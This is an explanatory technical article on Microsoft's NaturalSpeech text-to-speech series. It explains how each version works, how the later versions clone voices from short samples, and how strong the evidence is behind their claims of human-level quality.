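# Microsoft's NaturalSpeech 1, 2 and 3: how they work, their human-level claims and what was released

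## Where did NaturalSpeech come from, and how did the first version work?

NaturalSpeech is a series of three text-to-speech (TTS) systems, which turn written text into spoken audio, from Microsoft Research Asia and Azure Speech, the speech group of Microsoft's cloud business. *NaturalSpeech* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presented the first system in May 2022. It has one voice, that of the person who recorded all its training audio. *NaturalSpeech 2* (Shen, Ju and colleagues, 2023) followed in April 2023, and *NaturalSpeech 3* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which had co-authors at five universities in China and Japan, in March 2024. Both later systems can copy an unfamiliar voice from a short sample. Xu Tan of Microsoft was corresponding author on all three papers. Peer-reviewed versions came out in 2024, the first in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*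 and the second and third at the machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML, respectively.

### From text to sound

Some older speech synthesisers spliced together fragments of a voice actor's recordings, which kept the actor's timbre but left the stress and melody uneven. Others predicted acoustic measurements with statistical models and tended to sound muffled or buzzy. Neural networks displaced both over the 2010s. *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (Tan, Qin and colleagues, 2021) divides a modern system into text analysis, an acoustic model and a vocoder.

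Text analysis expands "1989" to "nineteen eighty nine" and converts spelling into phonemes, the basic sounds that distinguish words. The acoustic model turns the phonemes into a mel-spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy in each pitch band over time. In the Microsoft experiments described below, the picture has 80 bands, and a new column, or frame, begins roughly every 12 milliseconds. The vocoder then turns the spectrogram into a waveform, with 22,050 numbers for each second of audio.

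A text does not determine exactly how it should sound. In the survey's example, "Mary went to the store?", a speaker may stress "Mary" and "store" and let the pitch rise. Another speaker, or the same one a minute later, would time the sentence differently. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem because one sentence can have many correct recordings, of which the training data usually contain only one.

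Three measures recur in this literature. The mean opinion score (MOS) is listeners' average rating of single clips from 1 to 5. The comparative mean opinion score (CMOS) is their average preference between paired clips, from -3 to +3. CMOS picks up smaller differences than MOS because the listener hears both versions. Word error rate (WER) is the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the audio.

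### FastSpeech and FastSpeech 2

The leading neural systems of the late 2010s, such as Tacotron 2 and Transformer TTS, were autoregressive, meaning they generated the mel-spectrogram one frame at a time, with each frame depending on those before it. This was slow because a sentence needs hundreds of frames, and mistakes in early frames affected later ones. The systems also used attention, a set of learned weights, to match each new frame to a place in the text. When the weights jumped ahead or moved back, the voice skipped or repeated a word.

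*FastSpeech* (Ren, Qin and colleagues, 2019) generates all the frames in parallel, so it must first predict how long each phoneme lasts. A simple component called the length regulator then repeats each phoneme's vector to fill its predicted duration. If four phonemes have predicted durations of 2, 2, 3 and 1 frames, the regulator copies the first vector twice, the second twice, the third three times and the fourth once, giving eight frames. Multiplying the durations by 1.3 and rounding gives 3, 3, 4 and 1, which slows the voice, while multiplying by 0.5 gives 1, 1, 2 and 1, which speeds it up. Because each phoneme gets its own block of frames in the right order, the system doesn't need attention to align phonemes with frames, and so avoids the errors that occur when that alignment slips.

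To get the durations, Ren and colleagues first trained an autoregressive "teacher" model. They picked the attention weights that followed the text most closely and used them to count how many frames each phoneme took up. A small network then learned to predict those counts from the phonemes alone. The teacher also generated the mel-spectrograms that FastSpeech trained on, which were simpler and less varied than real ones and so easier to imitate.

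On one graphics processor, FastSpeech took an average of 0.025 seconds to produce a mel-spectrogram, compared with 6.7 seconds for Transformer TTS. That made it about 270 times faster, or 38 times faster with the vocoder's time included. On 50 sentences chosen to be hard, Tacotron 2 skipped or repeated words in 12 and Transformer TTS in 17, while FastSpeech did so in none. This improvement is real, but many of the sentences were spelled-out file paths, runs of digits and similar strings, so the 34% failure rate for Transformer TTS doesn't show how often it would fail on ordinary prose. Sound quality did not improve. FastSpeech scored 3.84 on MOS, slightly below the two older systems, while human recordings scored 4.41.

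In *FastSpeech 2*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2020) removed the teacher and trained on real mel-spectrograms, taking durations from a forced aligner, a tool that matches a transcript to its recording. On 50 hand-aligned clips, the aligner's phoneme boundaries were off by 12.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 19.7 for the teacher's. They also added predictors for pitch and energy, which carry much of the information missing from the text. The network trains with the true duration, pitch and energy measured from the recording, then uses predicted values when generating speech. Total training time fell from 53 hours to 17. In a new listening test, FastSpeech 2 had a MOS of 3.83, compared with 3.68 for FastSpeech and 4.30 for recordings. Removing the pitch input lowered quality by 0.245 CMOS, while removing the energy input lowered it by only 0.040.

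A variant, FastSpeech 2s, generated the waveform from phonemes without first producing a mel-spectrogram. It scored 3.71, lower than the two-stage version, so merging the two stages did not by itself improve the score.

### Where the quality went missing

By 2022 the gap between synthetic and human speech was small in mean opinion scores (MOS) but still audible in paired comparisons (CMOS). To find its source, Tan and colleagues studied a system that combined FastSpeech 2 with HiFi-GAN, a strong neural vocoder. Listeners rated this system 0.30 CMOS below recordings, and the team tested its parts one at a time by giving each part ideal inputs.

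| Component | What listeners compared | CMOS lost |
|---|---|---|
| Vocoder | Audio rebuilt from a real mel-spectrogram, against the recording | 0.04 |
| Mel-spectrogram decoder | Mel-spectrogram generated from real pitch and duration, against a real one | 0.15 |
| Pitch and duration prediction | Predicted values, against real ones | 0.14 |
| Phoneme encoder | The ordinary encoder, against one pre-trained on a large text corpus | 0.12 |

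The first three rows cover successive steps from the recording to the finished system, and their losses add up to 0.33, close to the 0.30 that listeners gave for the whole. The fourth row was measured differently because a phoneme encoder has no "true" output to compare against. Tan and colleagues instead improved the encoder and measured the gain, which must overlap with the losses in the first three rows. The vocoder's 0.04 also somewhat understates its loss in real use, where it works from predicted mel-spectrograms. Still, the results suggested that most of the loss came from the stages before the vocoder.

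Tan and colleagues named three causes. The first was a mismatch between training and use. The decoder trains on true pitch and duration and the vocoder on true mel-spectrograms, but in use both have to work from imperfect predictions. The second was the one-to-many problem, which separate predictors of pitch and duration only partly relieve. The third was that the networks lacked the capacity to extract good representations from phonemes or to model the full variety of speech.

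### Matching what text predicts to what speech contains

NaturalSpeech addresses these with a variational autoencoder (VAE), as an earlier TTS system, VITS, had done. Kim, Kong and Son built VITS at the Korean company Kakao Enterprise and the university KAIST, and described it in *Conditional Variational Autoencoder with Adversarial Learning for End-to-End Text-to-Speech* (2021). NaturalSpeech has the same basic structure. Of the four earlier systems in Microsoft's listening tests, VITS came closest to recordings, at -0.19 CMOS.

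In an autoencoder, one network (the encoder) compresses a recording, x, into a shorter sequence of vectors, z, with one vector per frame, and another (the decoder) rebuilds the waveform from z. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution for each frame (a mean and a spread), and the system draws z from it at random. This distribution of z given the speech is called the posterior, q(z|x). At synthesis time there is no recording to encode, so a separate network predicts a distribution for z from the phonemes, y. This is called the prior, p(z|y). If the two distributions match, the decoder will work as well with vectors drawn from the prior as with vectors drawn from real speech.

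The basic training loss has one term for each requirement:

loss = -log p(x|z) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|y) )

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is large when the decoder rebuilds the recording badly. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the average, over values of z drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of z's probability under the first to its probability under the second. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The two terms conflict because a z that holds every breath and waver of pitch makes reconstruction easy but can't be predicted from text. The posterior is therefore always richer than the prior, and four modules in NaturalSpeech either simplify the posterior or strengthen the prior.

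**Phoneme pre-training** strengthens the prior by improving the encoder that produces it. The training recordings came from LJSpeech, a public set of 13,100 clips, nearly 24 hours, of one English speaker, and its transcripts contain little text for learning how English sentences are structured. Tan and colleagues therefore converted 200 million sentences from a news corpus into phonemes, hid 15% of the units and trained the encoder to fill them in. The encoder would have learned little from predicting only the 182 phoneme symbols, so they also merged neighbouring phonemes into some 30,000 larger units and had it predict both levels at once. This stage used only text, so LJSpeech was still the only source of audio.

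**The differentiable durator** stretches the text to the length of the speech, because the text gives one vector per phoneme and the speech gives one per frame. FastSpeech did this by copying each vector a whole number of times, but training could not pass errors in the final audio back through that step to correct the durations. The durator makes every frame a weighted mixture of phoneme vectors, with learned weights that depend in part on the frame's distance from each phoneme's predicted start and end. A small change in duration then changes the mixture slightly, so the whole chain can be trained together. After a warm-up period, the system also trains on its own predicted durations, which removes one source of mismatch between training and use. The predicted sequence may then be longer or shorter than the recording, so the KL term uses a soft form of dynamic time warping, which aligns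 two sequences to minimize the total difference between them, with a small penalty for stretching either.

**The bidirectional flow** narrows the gap from both sides. A flow is an invertible function: whatever it maps from z′ to z, it can map back exactly. Run backward, it turns the complicated posterior into a simpler distribution over z′ that the text has a better chance of predicting. Run forward, it turns the simple text-based prior into a richer distribution over z. VITS has a flow too, but trains it only in the backward direction and then uses it forward at synthesis. NaturalSpeech has a loss for each:

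backward loss = KL( q(z′|x) ‖ p(z′|y) )

forward loss = KL( p(z|y) ‖ q(z|x) )

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the two losses penalize different errors. The backward loss grows when the text-based prior gives little probability to what occurs in real speech. The forward loss grows when the prior produces vectors that real speech would rarely yield, which a listener would hear as wrong. An invertible map also changes probability densities by a factor that depends on how much it stretches space. Tan and colleagues removed the scaling step from their flow to keep two-way training stable, which leaves only shifts and makes that factor one.

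**The memory bank** reduces how much information the posterior must carry. In an ordinary VAE, z has to contain every detail the decoder needs. Here the system uses z only as a query. It compares z with about a thousand stored vectors, blends them according to how well each matches, and passes the blend to the decoder. The bank can store fine acoustic detail, so z needs only enough information to select it. To initialise the bank, Tan and colleagues encoded every frame of the training recordings, grouped the results into a thousand clusters and stored the cluster centres, which training then refined.

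The full loss is the sum of the backward and forward terms, the reconstruction term (computed through the memory bank) and an end-to-end term. For the end-to-end term, the system generates audio from phonemes exactly as it will in use, and a discriminator, a network trained to tell real audio from generated, scores the result. Mel-spectrograms are used only as one of several ways to compare the rebuilt waveform with the original. Training ran for 15,000 passes over the data on eight graphics processors. The first 1,000 passes were the warm-up, which used durations from an alignment search and no memory bank, and the last 2,000 adjusted only the durator.

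### One sentence through the system

Tan, Chen and colleagues' demo page for *NaturalSpeech* pairs generated clips with recordings of the same text. One of the texts ends "first as cornet, and then lieutenant, in the 10th Hussars". Here "10th" must first be written out as "tenth", and a conversion tool then turns the words into phonemes. The pre-trained encoder gives each phoneme a vector of 192 numbers that also reflects the phonemes around it.

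The durator predicts how long each phoneme lasts. A four-second phrase has about 345 frames, and for each frame the durator supplies a mean and a spread, from which the system draws a random z′. A second run would draw different values and give a slightly different reading, but the timing would be the same because the duration predictor outputs a single figure per phoneme. VITS, by contrast, also draws its durations at random. The flow, run forward, maps z′ to z. The system uses each z to query the memory bank, and the decoder expands each resulting vector into 256 audio samples, or roughly 88,000 for the phrase. The encoder that produced the posterior is not used, because there is no recording for it to encode.

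### What each part contributed, and at what cost

Listeners rated the complete system 0.01 CMOS below human recordings. Tan and colleagues also removed or replaced one module at a time and compared each result with the complete system. Replacing the durator with hard copying lowered the CMOS score the most, by 0.12. Removing phoneme pre-training lowered it by 0.09, as did training the flow only in the backward direction. Using an ordinary VAE without the memory bank lowered it by 0.06.

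These figures are better evidence for the general design than for the ranking of its parts. Tan and colleagues gave no error bars or significance tests for them, so a drop of 0.06 on a scale six points wide is hard to tell from noise. The gains from the four modules sum to 0.36, but VITS, which lacks all four and is otherwise very similar to NaturalSpeech, trailed it by only 0.20 in the same paper, so some of the modules probably fix the same faults.

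The finished system is small, with 28.7 million parameters at synthesis, slightly fewer than the first FastSpeech had without a vocoder. The posterior encoder (7.2 million) and the discriminators (46.7 million) are used only in training. On a single V100 graphics processor, NaturalSpeech needed 0.013 seconds of computing per second of audio, compared with 0.014 for VITS and 0.011 for FastSpeech 2 with HiFi-GAN. Grad-TTS, which generates mel-spectrograms by gradually removing noise, needed 4.12 seconds at its full 1,000 steps and 0.082 at ten.

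## How do NaturalSpeech 2 and 3 copy a voice from a few seconds of audio?

NaturalSpeech 2 and 3 can read any text in a person's voice using about three seconds of that person's speech, with no recordings of them in the training data. This is called zero-shot voice cloning. Both designs respond to weaknesses in VALL-E, a system that Microsoft researchers presented in January 2023, three months before NaturalSpeech 2.

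### The trouble with long sequences

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, designed VALL-E to work like a text generator. A neural codec, a trained encoder and decoder that compress and rebuild audio, turns speech into a sequence of whole numbers called tokens. A language model takes the phonemes of a text and the tokens of a three-second sample and predicts the tokens that should follow. The codec's decoder then turns the predicted tokens into sound.

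The codec needs several tokens for each frame. Its encoder produces one vector per frame, and a quantizer replaces that vector with the closest of 1,024 stored ones, keeping only the stored vector's number. The match is rough, so another quantizer does the same with the difference between the two vectors, and so on. NaturalSpeech 2 and 3 use 12.5-millisecond frames, so ten seconds of speech is 800 frames, or 6,400 tokens with eight quantizers. Shen and colleagues argued that autoregressive models accumulate errors over such long sequences. Using fewer quantizers shortens the sequence but loses fine detail in the sound.

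This argument only partly applies to VALL-E. Its codec uses slightly longer frames, so ten seconds of speech takes 750 frames and 6,000 tokens. VALL-E generates only the first quantizer's 750 tokens one at a time, then fills in each of the other seven layers in a single parallel pass. Wang and colleagues did report unclear, missing and duplicated words, which they blamed mainly on the autoregressive part, and a word error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.2% for real recordings. They kept that part because it determines the length of the speech during generation, so they didn't need a separate component to predict how fast an unfamiliar speaker talks.

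### NaturalSpeech 2: vectors instead of tokens

NaturalSpeech 2 also uses a codec, but it predicts vectors rather than token numbers. The codec has 16 quantizers, which would give 12,800 tokens for ten seconds of audio. The system instead adds up the 16 stored vectors for each frame and predicts their sum, which is a single vector of 256 numbers, so ten seconds is always 800 vectors. Shen and colleagues call these vectors continuous. Strictly, each is a sum of entries from fixed lists, but so many sums are possible that the difference hardly matters. They kept the quantizers because token numbers take less storage than vectors and provide an extra check during training.

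A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, produces the vectors. During training, the system mixes the true vectors, z₀, with random noise:

zₜ = a(t) · z₀ + √(1 − a(t)²) · noise

Here t runs from 0 to 1. With the noise schedule in the paper, a(t) falls from 1 at the start to about 0.28 halfway and below 0.01 at the end, when almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives the noisy vectors, the value of t and information about the text, and predicts the clean vectors, ẑ₀. Many diffusion models predict the "score" instead, which is the direction in which noisy data become more probable. Shen and colleagues found that predicting clean data gave better speech, and calculated the score from that prediction. The loss has three parts:

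loss = ‖ẑ₀ − z₀‖² + score error + 0.1 · token error

The token error measures how clearly the prediction identifies the correct stored vector for each quantizer in turn. Without it, WER rose from 2.01% to 3.03%.

The system produces speech by starting with noise for the whole sentence and cleaning it in 150 steps. Each step revises all the frames together, so a longer sentence doesn't need more steps, and later steps can still correct an error in one frame.

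The text information comes from a phoneme encoder and two predictors, one for duration and one for pitch. A length regulator then stretches the phoneme sequence, as in FastSpeech. Training uses true durations and pitch rather than predicted ones, which brings back some of the mismatch between training and use that the first NaturalSpeech had reduced.

### How the sample guides the voice

During training, the system cuts a random segment from each clip as the sample, or speech prompt, and learns to generate the rest. Both pieces come from the same speaker, so copying the prompt's voice, pace and melody reduces the loss. Training this way requires no speaker labels. After training, the system needs only the sample's audio, while VALL-E also needs its transcript.

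An encoder turns a three-second prompt into 240 vectors, one per frame. The duration and pitch predictors attend to all of these, but the diffusion model uses only a summary of 32 vectors, which 32 learned queries extract from the 240. Layers of the diffusion network attend to that summary and use the result to scale and shift their own values.

Shen and colleagues added the summary because direct access to the prompt exposed too much detail and misled generation. Removing the summary lowered CMOS by 0.13 and raised WER to 2.65%. When they removed the prompt from the duration and pitch predictors, the system still pronounced the words correctly but with poor prosody, and CMOS fell by 0.45. When they removed the prompt from the diffusion model, training did not converge.

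### What NaturalSpeech 2 gained

NaturalSpeech 2 has about 400 million parameters and was trained on 44,000 hours of English audiobooks by 5,490 readers. Shen and colleagues tested it on LibriSpeech, a public collection of read English, with speakers who were not in the training data. In the 2023 preprint, its word error rate was 2.26%, compared with 7.10% for YourTTS, an earlier voice-cloning system, and 1.94% for real recordings. YourTTS had trained on far less speech, so the gap between the two systems reflects data as well as design. On the 50 hard sentences from the FastSpeech tests, NaturalSpeech 2 did not skip or repeat any words.

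The preprint's listening comparison with VALL-E was too weak to show how either system performs on ordinary text, because it used only 16 clips, all chosen for VALL-E's demo page. Shen and colleagues downloaded the clips and generated the same sentences with NaturalSpeech 2. Listeners preferred NaturalSpeech 2 by 0.31 CMOS and rated its similarity to the sample voice (SMOS, on a scale from 1 to 5) at 3.83, compared with 3.53 for VALL-E.

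The version published at ICLR in 2024 has a better test. Shen and colleagues built their own VALL-E with the same codec and training data as NaturalSpeech 2 and about the same size. Its WER was 5.72%, compared with 2.01% for NaturalSpeech 2 in this version of the paper, and it made errors in 25 of the 50 hard sentences. A version of FastSpeech 2 that they adapted to take a speech prompt and predict the codec's vectors had a WER of 2.10%. Most of NaturalSpeech 2's gain in word accuracy over VALL-E therefore probably came from explicit durations and parallel generation, which FastSpeech 2 already had, rather than from diffusion.

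Diffusion seems to matter more for how natural the speech sounds. In listening tests, the adapted FastSpeech 2 scored 0.53 CMOS below NaturalSpeech 2, and the rebuilt VALL-E scored 0.29 below. These margins may somewhat overstate NaturalSpeech 2's advantage, since Shen and colleagues generated several versions of each of its clips and filtered them with an automatic scoring model. NaturalSpeech 2 took 0.37 seconds to generate each second of audio, compared with 4.52 for VALL-E, but was 33 times slower than FastSpeech 2. Cutting the diffusion steps from 150 to 20 reduced the time to 0.05 seconds but lowered the rating by 0.21 CMOS.

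NaturalSpeech 2 can also sing in a person's voice using only a sample of their ordinary speech. Shen and colleagues added about 30 hours of songs from the web to the training data, after using software to remove the accompaniment. The system takes the pitch and duration of every note from a real singing recording, rather than working out a tune from the lyrics, and takes the voice from the speech prompt. They acknowledged that the singing was not as good as the speech, which they blamed on the small amount and poor quality of the singing data.

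### NaturalSpeech 3: taking speech apart

Each vector in NaturalSpeech 2 mixes the words, the melody, the speaker's voice and the sound of the recording, so the diffusion model has to predict all of them at once. Ju and colleagues designed FACodec, the codec for NaturalSpeech 3, to store them separately. It represents timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognisable, with one vector for the whole clip. For each frame, it produces one token for prosody, two for content and three for acoustic detail, which mostly adds high frequencies. Ten seconds of speech becomes 4,800 tokens and a timbre vector, which the decoder combines to rebuild the audio.

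A codec trained only to rebuild the audio could put pitch in the content tokens or words in the detail tokens and still rebuild it accurately. Ju and colleagues used four techniques to keep each kind of information in its intended tokens.

Before choosing a token, the codec compresses the encoder's output to eight numbers. This information bottleneck leaves little room in each token for information that belongs elsewhere. Without it, swapping the timbre vector produced a voice somewhere between the old speaker's and the new one's.

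The codec is trained to predict pitch from the prosody tokens, phonemes from the content tokens and the speaker's identity from the timbre vector. The pitch target is normalised, so it describes how pitch rises and falls rather than how high the voice is.

Gradient reversal removes information from tokens where it doesn't belong. For example, a small network predicts pitch from the content tokens. Training improves this network's predictions but flips the sign of the correction passed back to the codec, so the codec changes to make pitch harder to predict. Ju and colleagues did the same for phonemes in the prosody tokens, for both pitch and phonemes in the detail tokens, and for speaker identity in all three combined. When they removed the reversal from the detail tokens, they could hear some of the words and pitch changes in audio rebuilt from detail and timbre alone.

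Detail dropout randomly hides the detail tokens during training. When they are hidden, the decoder has to rebuild the speech from content, prosody and timbre alone, at lower quality, so the codec can't rely on the detail tokens to carry the words.

### Generating one attribute at a time

NaturalSpeech 3 uses a form of diffusion that masks tokens instead of adding noise to vectors. During training, the system masks a random share of the tokens and learns to fill them in. To generate speech, it starts with every token masked and predicts them all, then keeps the most probable predictions and masks the rest again. After each step, the share still masked is sin(πt/2), where t falls from 1 to 0. Ten seconds of prosody has 800 tokens, so with four evenly spaced steps the system would have kept 61 after the first step, 235 after the second, 494 after the third and all 800 after the last.

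NaturalSpeech 3 generates durations first, then prosody, content and acoustic detail, and each stage can use the results of earlier stages. FACodec splits the voice sample in the same way, so each stage receives only the matching part of the sample, such as the prosody tokens for the prosody stage. The system passes the sample's timbre vector straight to the decoder instead of generating one, so the diffusion model has less to learn.

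At most stages, the network runs both with and without the sample, and the system exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, makes the output follow the sample more closely. Counting both runs, the network runs 60 times per sentence, and each second of audio takes 0.30 seconds to compute. Using one step per stage instead of four cuts the time to 0.07 seconds with almost no loss of speaker similarity, but an automatic quality score falls from 4.30 to 4.01.

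### Swapping voices and mixing attributes

FACodec can convert one person's recording into another's voice without diffusion. It keeps the recording's content, prosody and detail tokens, replaces the timbre vector with the other person's, and decodes the result. NaturalSpeech 2 could also convert voices, but it had to turn the recording into noise and then rebuild it with the new speaker's prompt. In Ju and colleagues' test, FACodec scored 0.86 for similarity to the target speaker, just below the 0.87 of UniAudio, a model trained for the task. FACodec had a lower word error rate, at 3.46% compared with UniAudio's 4.80%.

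The same separation lets NaturalSpeech 3 take timbre from one clip, prosody from another and speed from a third. Ju and colleagues demonstrated this with audio samples but did not measure how well it worked.

*FC-TTS* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested the separation on harder material, using FACodec to replace the timbre of actors' emotional speech with that of calm audiobook readers. Speaker similarity was only 0.27, and WER was 8.40% even though the recordings contained just two short sentences. The paper's own system, which combines FACodec's timbre vector and prosody tokens with a new decoder, scored 0.48 and 0.18%. Lee and colleagues were testing a competitor, and they used only the codec because Microsoft had not released the full NaturalSpeech 3. Still, the result suggests that the attributes are only partly separate and that unusual combinations of voice and style can fail.

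### Did the separation help?

Ju and colleagues compared systems on 40 LibriSpeech sentences, each from a different speaker. Sim-O is an automatic score, with a maximum of 1, for how closely the generated voice matches the original sample. Voicebox, Meta's voice-cloning system, fills in missing parts of a mel-spectrogram.

| System | Sim-O | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.68 | 1.94 |
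| NaturalSpeech 3 | 0.67 | 1.81 |
| Voicebox, samples from its developers | 0.64 | 2.03 |
| NaturalSpeech 2 | 0.55 | 1.94 |
| NaturalSpeech 3 without factorization | 0.55 | 2.49 |
| Voicebox, rebuilt by Ju and colleagues | 0.48 | 2.14 |
| VALL-E, rebuilt by Ju and colleagues | 0.47 | 6.11 |

NaturalSpeech 3 clearly copies voices better than NaturalSpeech 2, but its lead over the original Voicebox is small given that the test had only 40 sentences. The two Voicebox rows show how much a rebuilt competitor's results can differ from the original's. Meta trained the original on 60,000 hours of its own data, while Ju and colleagues trained their copy on Librilight, the 60,000-hour audiobook collection they used for NaturalSpeech 3. Whether NaturalSpeech 3 has a lower WER than real recordings depends on the speech recogniser. With a more advanced one, real recordings had a WER of 0.68%, compared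 with 1.13% for NaturalSpeech 3 and 1.24% for NaturalSpeech 2.

The row without factorization, in which speech is not separated into attributes, tests the design most directly. Removing factorization lowered Sim-O by 0.12 and CMOS by 0.25, and raised WER from 1.81% to 2.49%. But Ju and colleagues changed several things at once. They replaced FACodec with their own implementation of an older codec, SoundStream, which rebuilt audio less accurately at the same bitrate, and the system lost its direct copy of the timbre. Some of the decline in performance may therefore come from the weaker codec.

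A second experiment also supports the design. When the rebuilt VALL-E used FACodec's tokens, its Sim-O rose from 0.47 to 0.57 and its CMOS rose by 0.24. Its WER fell only from 6.11% to 5.60%, so separating the attributes improved the voice much more than it reduced skipped and repeated words.

NaturalSpeech 3 also copied emotional prosody better than NaturalSpeech 2. When Ju and colleagues gave it samples of actors expressing eight emotions, an automatic classifier matched 52% of its clips to the right emotion, compared with 25% for NaturalSpeech 2.

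### More data and a larger model

Ju and colleagues also trained NaturalSpeech 3 at several sizes and tested it on an internal set of clips.

| Training data (hours) | Parameters | Sim-O | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 million | 0.64 | 3.94 |
| 60,000 | 500 million | 0.72 | 3.03 |
| 200,000 | 500 million | 0.73 | 2.11 |
| 200,000 | 1 billion | 0.78 | 1.71 |

Every increase helped, and even 1,000 hours was enough for a fairly close copy of a voice. But the test set had only 30 clips. If they averaged 20 words each, the improvement in WER from doubling the model would mean only two or three fewer wrong words. These Sim-O scores are also not comparable with those on LibriSpeech, where the 500-million-parameter model trained on 60,000 hours scored 0.67 rather than 0.72.

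### Later systems

*DiFlow-TTS* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2025) uses FACodec's tokens but generates prosody and acoustic detail together instead of one after the other. Other researchers have returned to autoregressive generation, which produces speech step by step. *VALL-E 2* (2024) reports stable output without duration or pitch information, *DisCo-Speech* (2025) pairs a standard language model with a new codec that separates speech attributes, and *Stable Autoregressive Speech Generation with Low-Frame-Rate High-Dimensional Continuous Tokens* (2026) applies autoregressive generation to continuous representations.

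## Was the speech really as good as a human recording?

In this literature, "human-level quality" has the meaning Tan and colleagues gave it in the first NaturalSpeech paper. A system reaches it on a given test set if there is no statistically significant difference between listeners' scores for its speech and their scores for human recordings of the same text. The claim applies only to that test set. Tan and colleagues added that they did not mean a system could "surpass or replace human" speakers.

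### The 2022 protocol

More than 20 native speakers judge at least 50 utterances, comparing the synthetic version of each with the human recording. To pass, the system needs a comparative mean opinion score (CMOS) close to 0 and a p-value above 0.05 on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

That test drops the ties, ranks the remaining preferences by size, and compares the rank totals for each side. Suppose five judges score a system -1, 0, +1, -2 and -1 against the recording. The zero drops out, the three scores of size 1 share the average rank of 2, and the score of size 2 gets rank 4. The ranks total 8 for the recording and 2 for the system. The p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least this large if listeners had no real preference. Five ratings are too few to establish a preference, but the same imbalance over a thousand would give a tiny p-value.

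Earlier claims of parity had rested on MOS, which involves no direct comparison. Microsoft itself had used MOS to claim that Uni-TTSv4, a model for its Azure speech service, matched human recordings. Tan and colleagues showed that MOS could miss a difference that direct comparison detected. VITS, the best of the four older systems they tested, had a MOS of 4.49, compared with 4.52 for recordings. The difference was not significant (p = 0.24), so VITS would already have counted as human-level by MOS. When listeners compared it with recordings directly, it scored -0.19 (p = 0.00029).

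MOS did separate the other three systems from recordings, but it is noisy because some listeners are generous and some sentences sound better than others. In a second MOS test in the same paper, VITS scored 4.43 instead of 4.49, a shift twice as large as its original gap to the recordings. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns against comparing MOS values from separate listening tests. A paired comparison such as CMOS cancels out much of the variation between listeners and sentences. *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark for TTS systems that approach human quality, recommends CMOS for fine distinctions when MOS scores bunch together near the top.

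### The first system passes

NaturalSpeech scored -0.01 CMOS against human recordings, with a p-value of 0.69. The test used 50 utterances and 20 judges, one judge short of the paper's own guideline. The system's MOS was 4.56, compared with 4.58 for the recordings.

Some recordings in LJSpeech, which supplied both the training data and the test clips, have odd rises and falls in rhythm. According to a footnote, Tan and colleagues let the judges exclude these, and without the exclusion NaturalSpeech scored 0.09 above the recordings. The exclusion therefore made the test harder for the system, which counts in the paper's favour. However, the choice of recordings can move the result by 0.10, which is half the distance between VITS and a human reader. The footnote omits the number of excluded clips and whether the judges who excluded them also did the rating. If they did, they may have known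 which clips were human.

The test set was also easy because Tan and colleagues split LJSpeech at random, with 12,500 clips for training and 500 for testing. The test sentences therefore came from the same books as the training sentences, in the same voice and style. The result shows that NaturalSpeech could read individual new sentences of this familiar material about as well as the original reader. Tan and colleagues left expressive voices, long audiobook passages and singing to future work.

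### How much can "no significant difference" rule out?

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the test is too small to detect it. The protocol's minimum numbers matter because the definition alone is easier to meet with a smaller test.

The effect of size is easy to estimate under two assumptions, neither of which comes from the papers. Suppose that every rating is independent of the others and that ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they scatter) of 1 point. This is roughly the scatter that the published p-values for three of the four older systems imply. The 95% margin of error is then:

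margin = 1.96 × 1 / √(number of ratings)

A test with 50 utterances and 20 judges produces 1,000 ratings and a margin of error of about 0.06, while one with 20 utterances and 12 judges produces 240 ratings and a margin of about 0.13. An observed gap of 0.08 would be statistically significant only in the larger test. If the true gap were 0.08, the larger test would detect it about 70% of the time and the smaller one about 25%. With only ten ratings, the margin would be 0.62, and even FastSpeech 2, at -0.30, would usually pass as human-level.

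On these assumptions, the result for the first NaturalSpeech is strong. A score of -0.01 with a margin of 0.06 puts the true value between about -0.07 and +0.05, so a gap as large as VITS's is very unlikely. This is better evidence than the p-value, which by itself shows only that the test did not find a difference. To show equality properly, researchers would decide beforehand the largest gap that would be too small to matter, then check that the whole range falls within that limit in either direction.

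The real margins are wider because ratings of the same sentence tend to agree. If the true gap also varied from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 0.3, the margins would grow to 0.10 and 0.18, and neither test could reliably detect a gap of 0.08. Testing more sentences would narrow these margins much more than adding judges would.

### Versions 2 and 3

The later systems had the harder task of matching recordings of many unfamiliar speakers, and their tests were weaker. The table gives every score relative to human recordings, so a negative number means that listeners preferred the human recording.

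| System | Test set | CMOS | Utterances | Judges | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 protocol | any | close to 0 | at least 50 | more than 20 | above 0.05 |
| NaturalSpeech | LJSpeech | -0.01 | 50 | 20 | 0.69 |
| NaturalSpeech 2 | LibriSpeech | -0.04 | 20 | 12 | none given |
| NaturalSpeech 2 | VCTK | +0.30 | 20 | 12 | none given |
| NaturalSpeech 3 | LibriSpeech | -0.08 | 20 | 12 | none given |
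| NaturalSpeech 3 | RAVDESS | -0.17 | 20 | 12 | none given |

Neither of the later papers makes clear whether 20 utterances came from each test set or 20 from the two combined. The table and the estimates below are based on 20 from each, the more favourable reading.

In the 2023 preprint of *NaturalSpeech 2*, Shen and colleagues described the LibriSpeech result as on par with recordings. With 240 ratings, the true value could lie anywhere from about -0.17 to +0.09. The comparison was also uneven, because a scoring model had filtered the system's clips, while the human reader had a single take. It therefore tested the best speech NaturalSpeech 2 could produce with some help, which is a fair test for an audiobook publisher but weaker evidence of the system's typical output.

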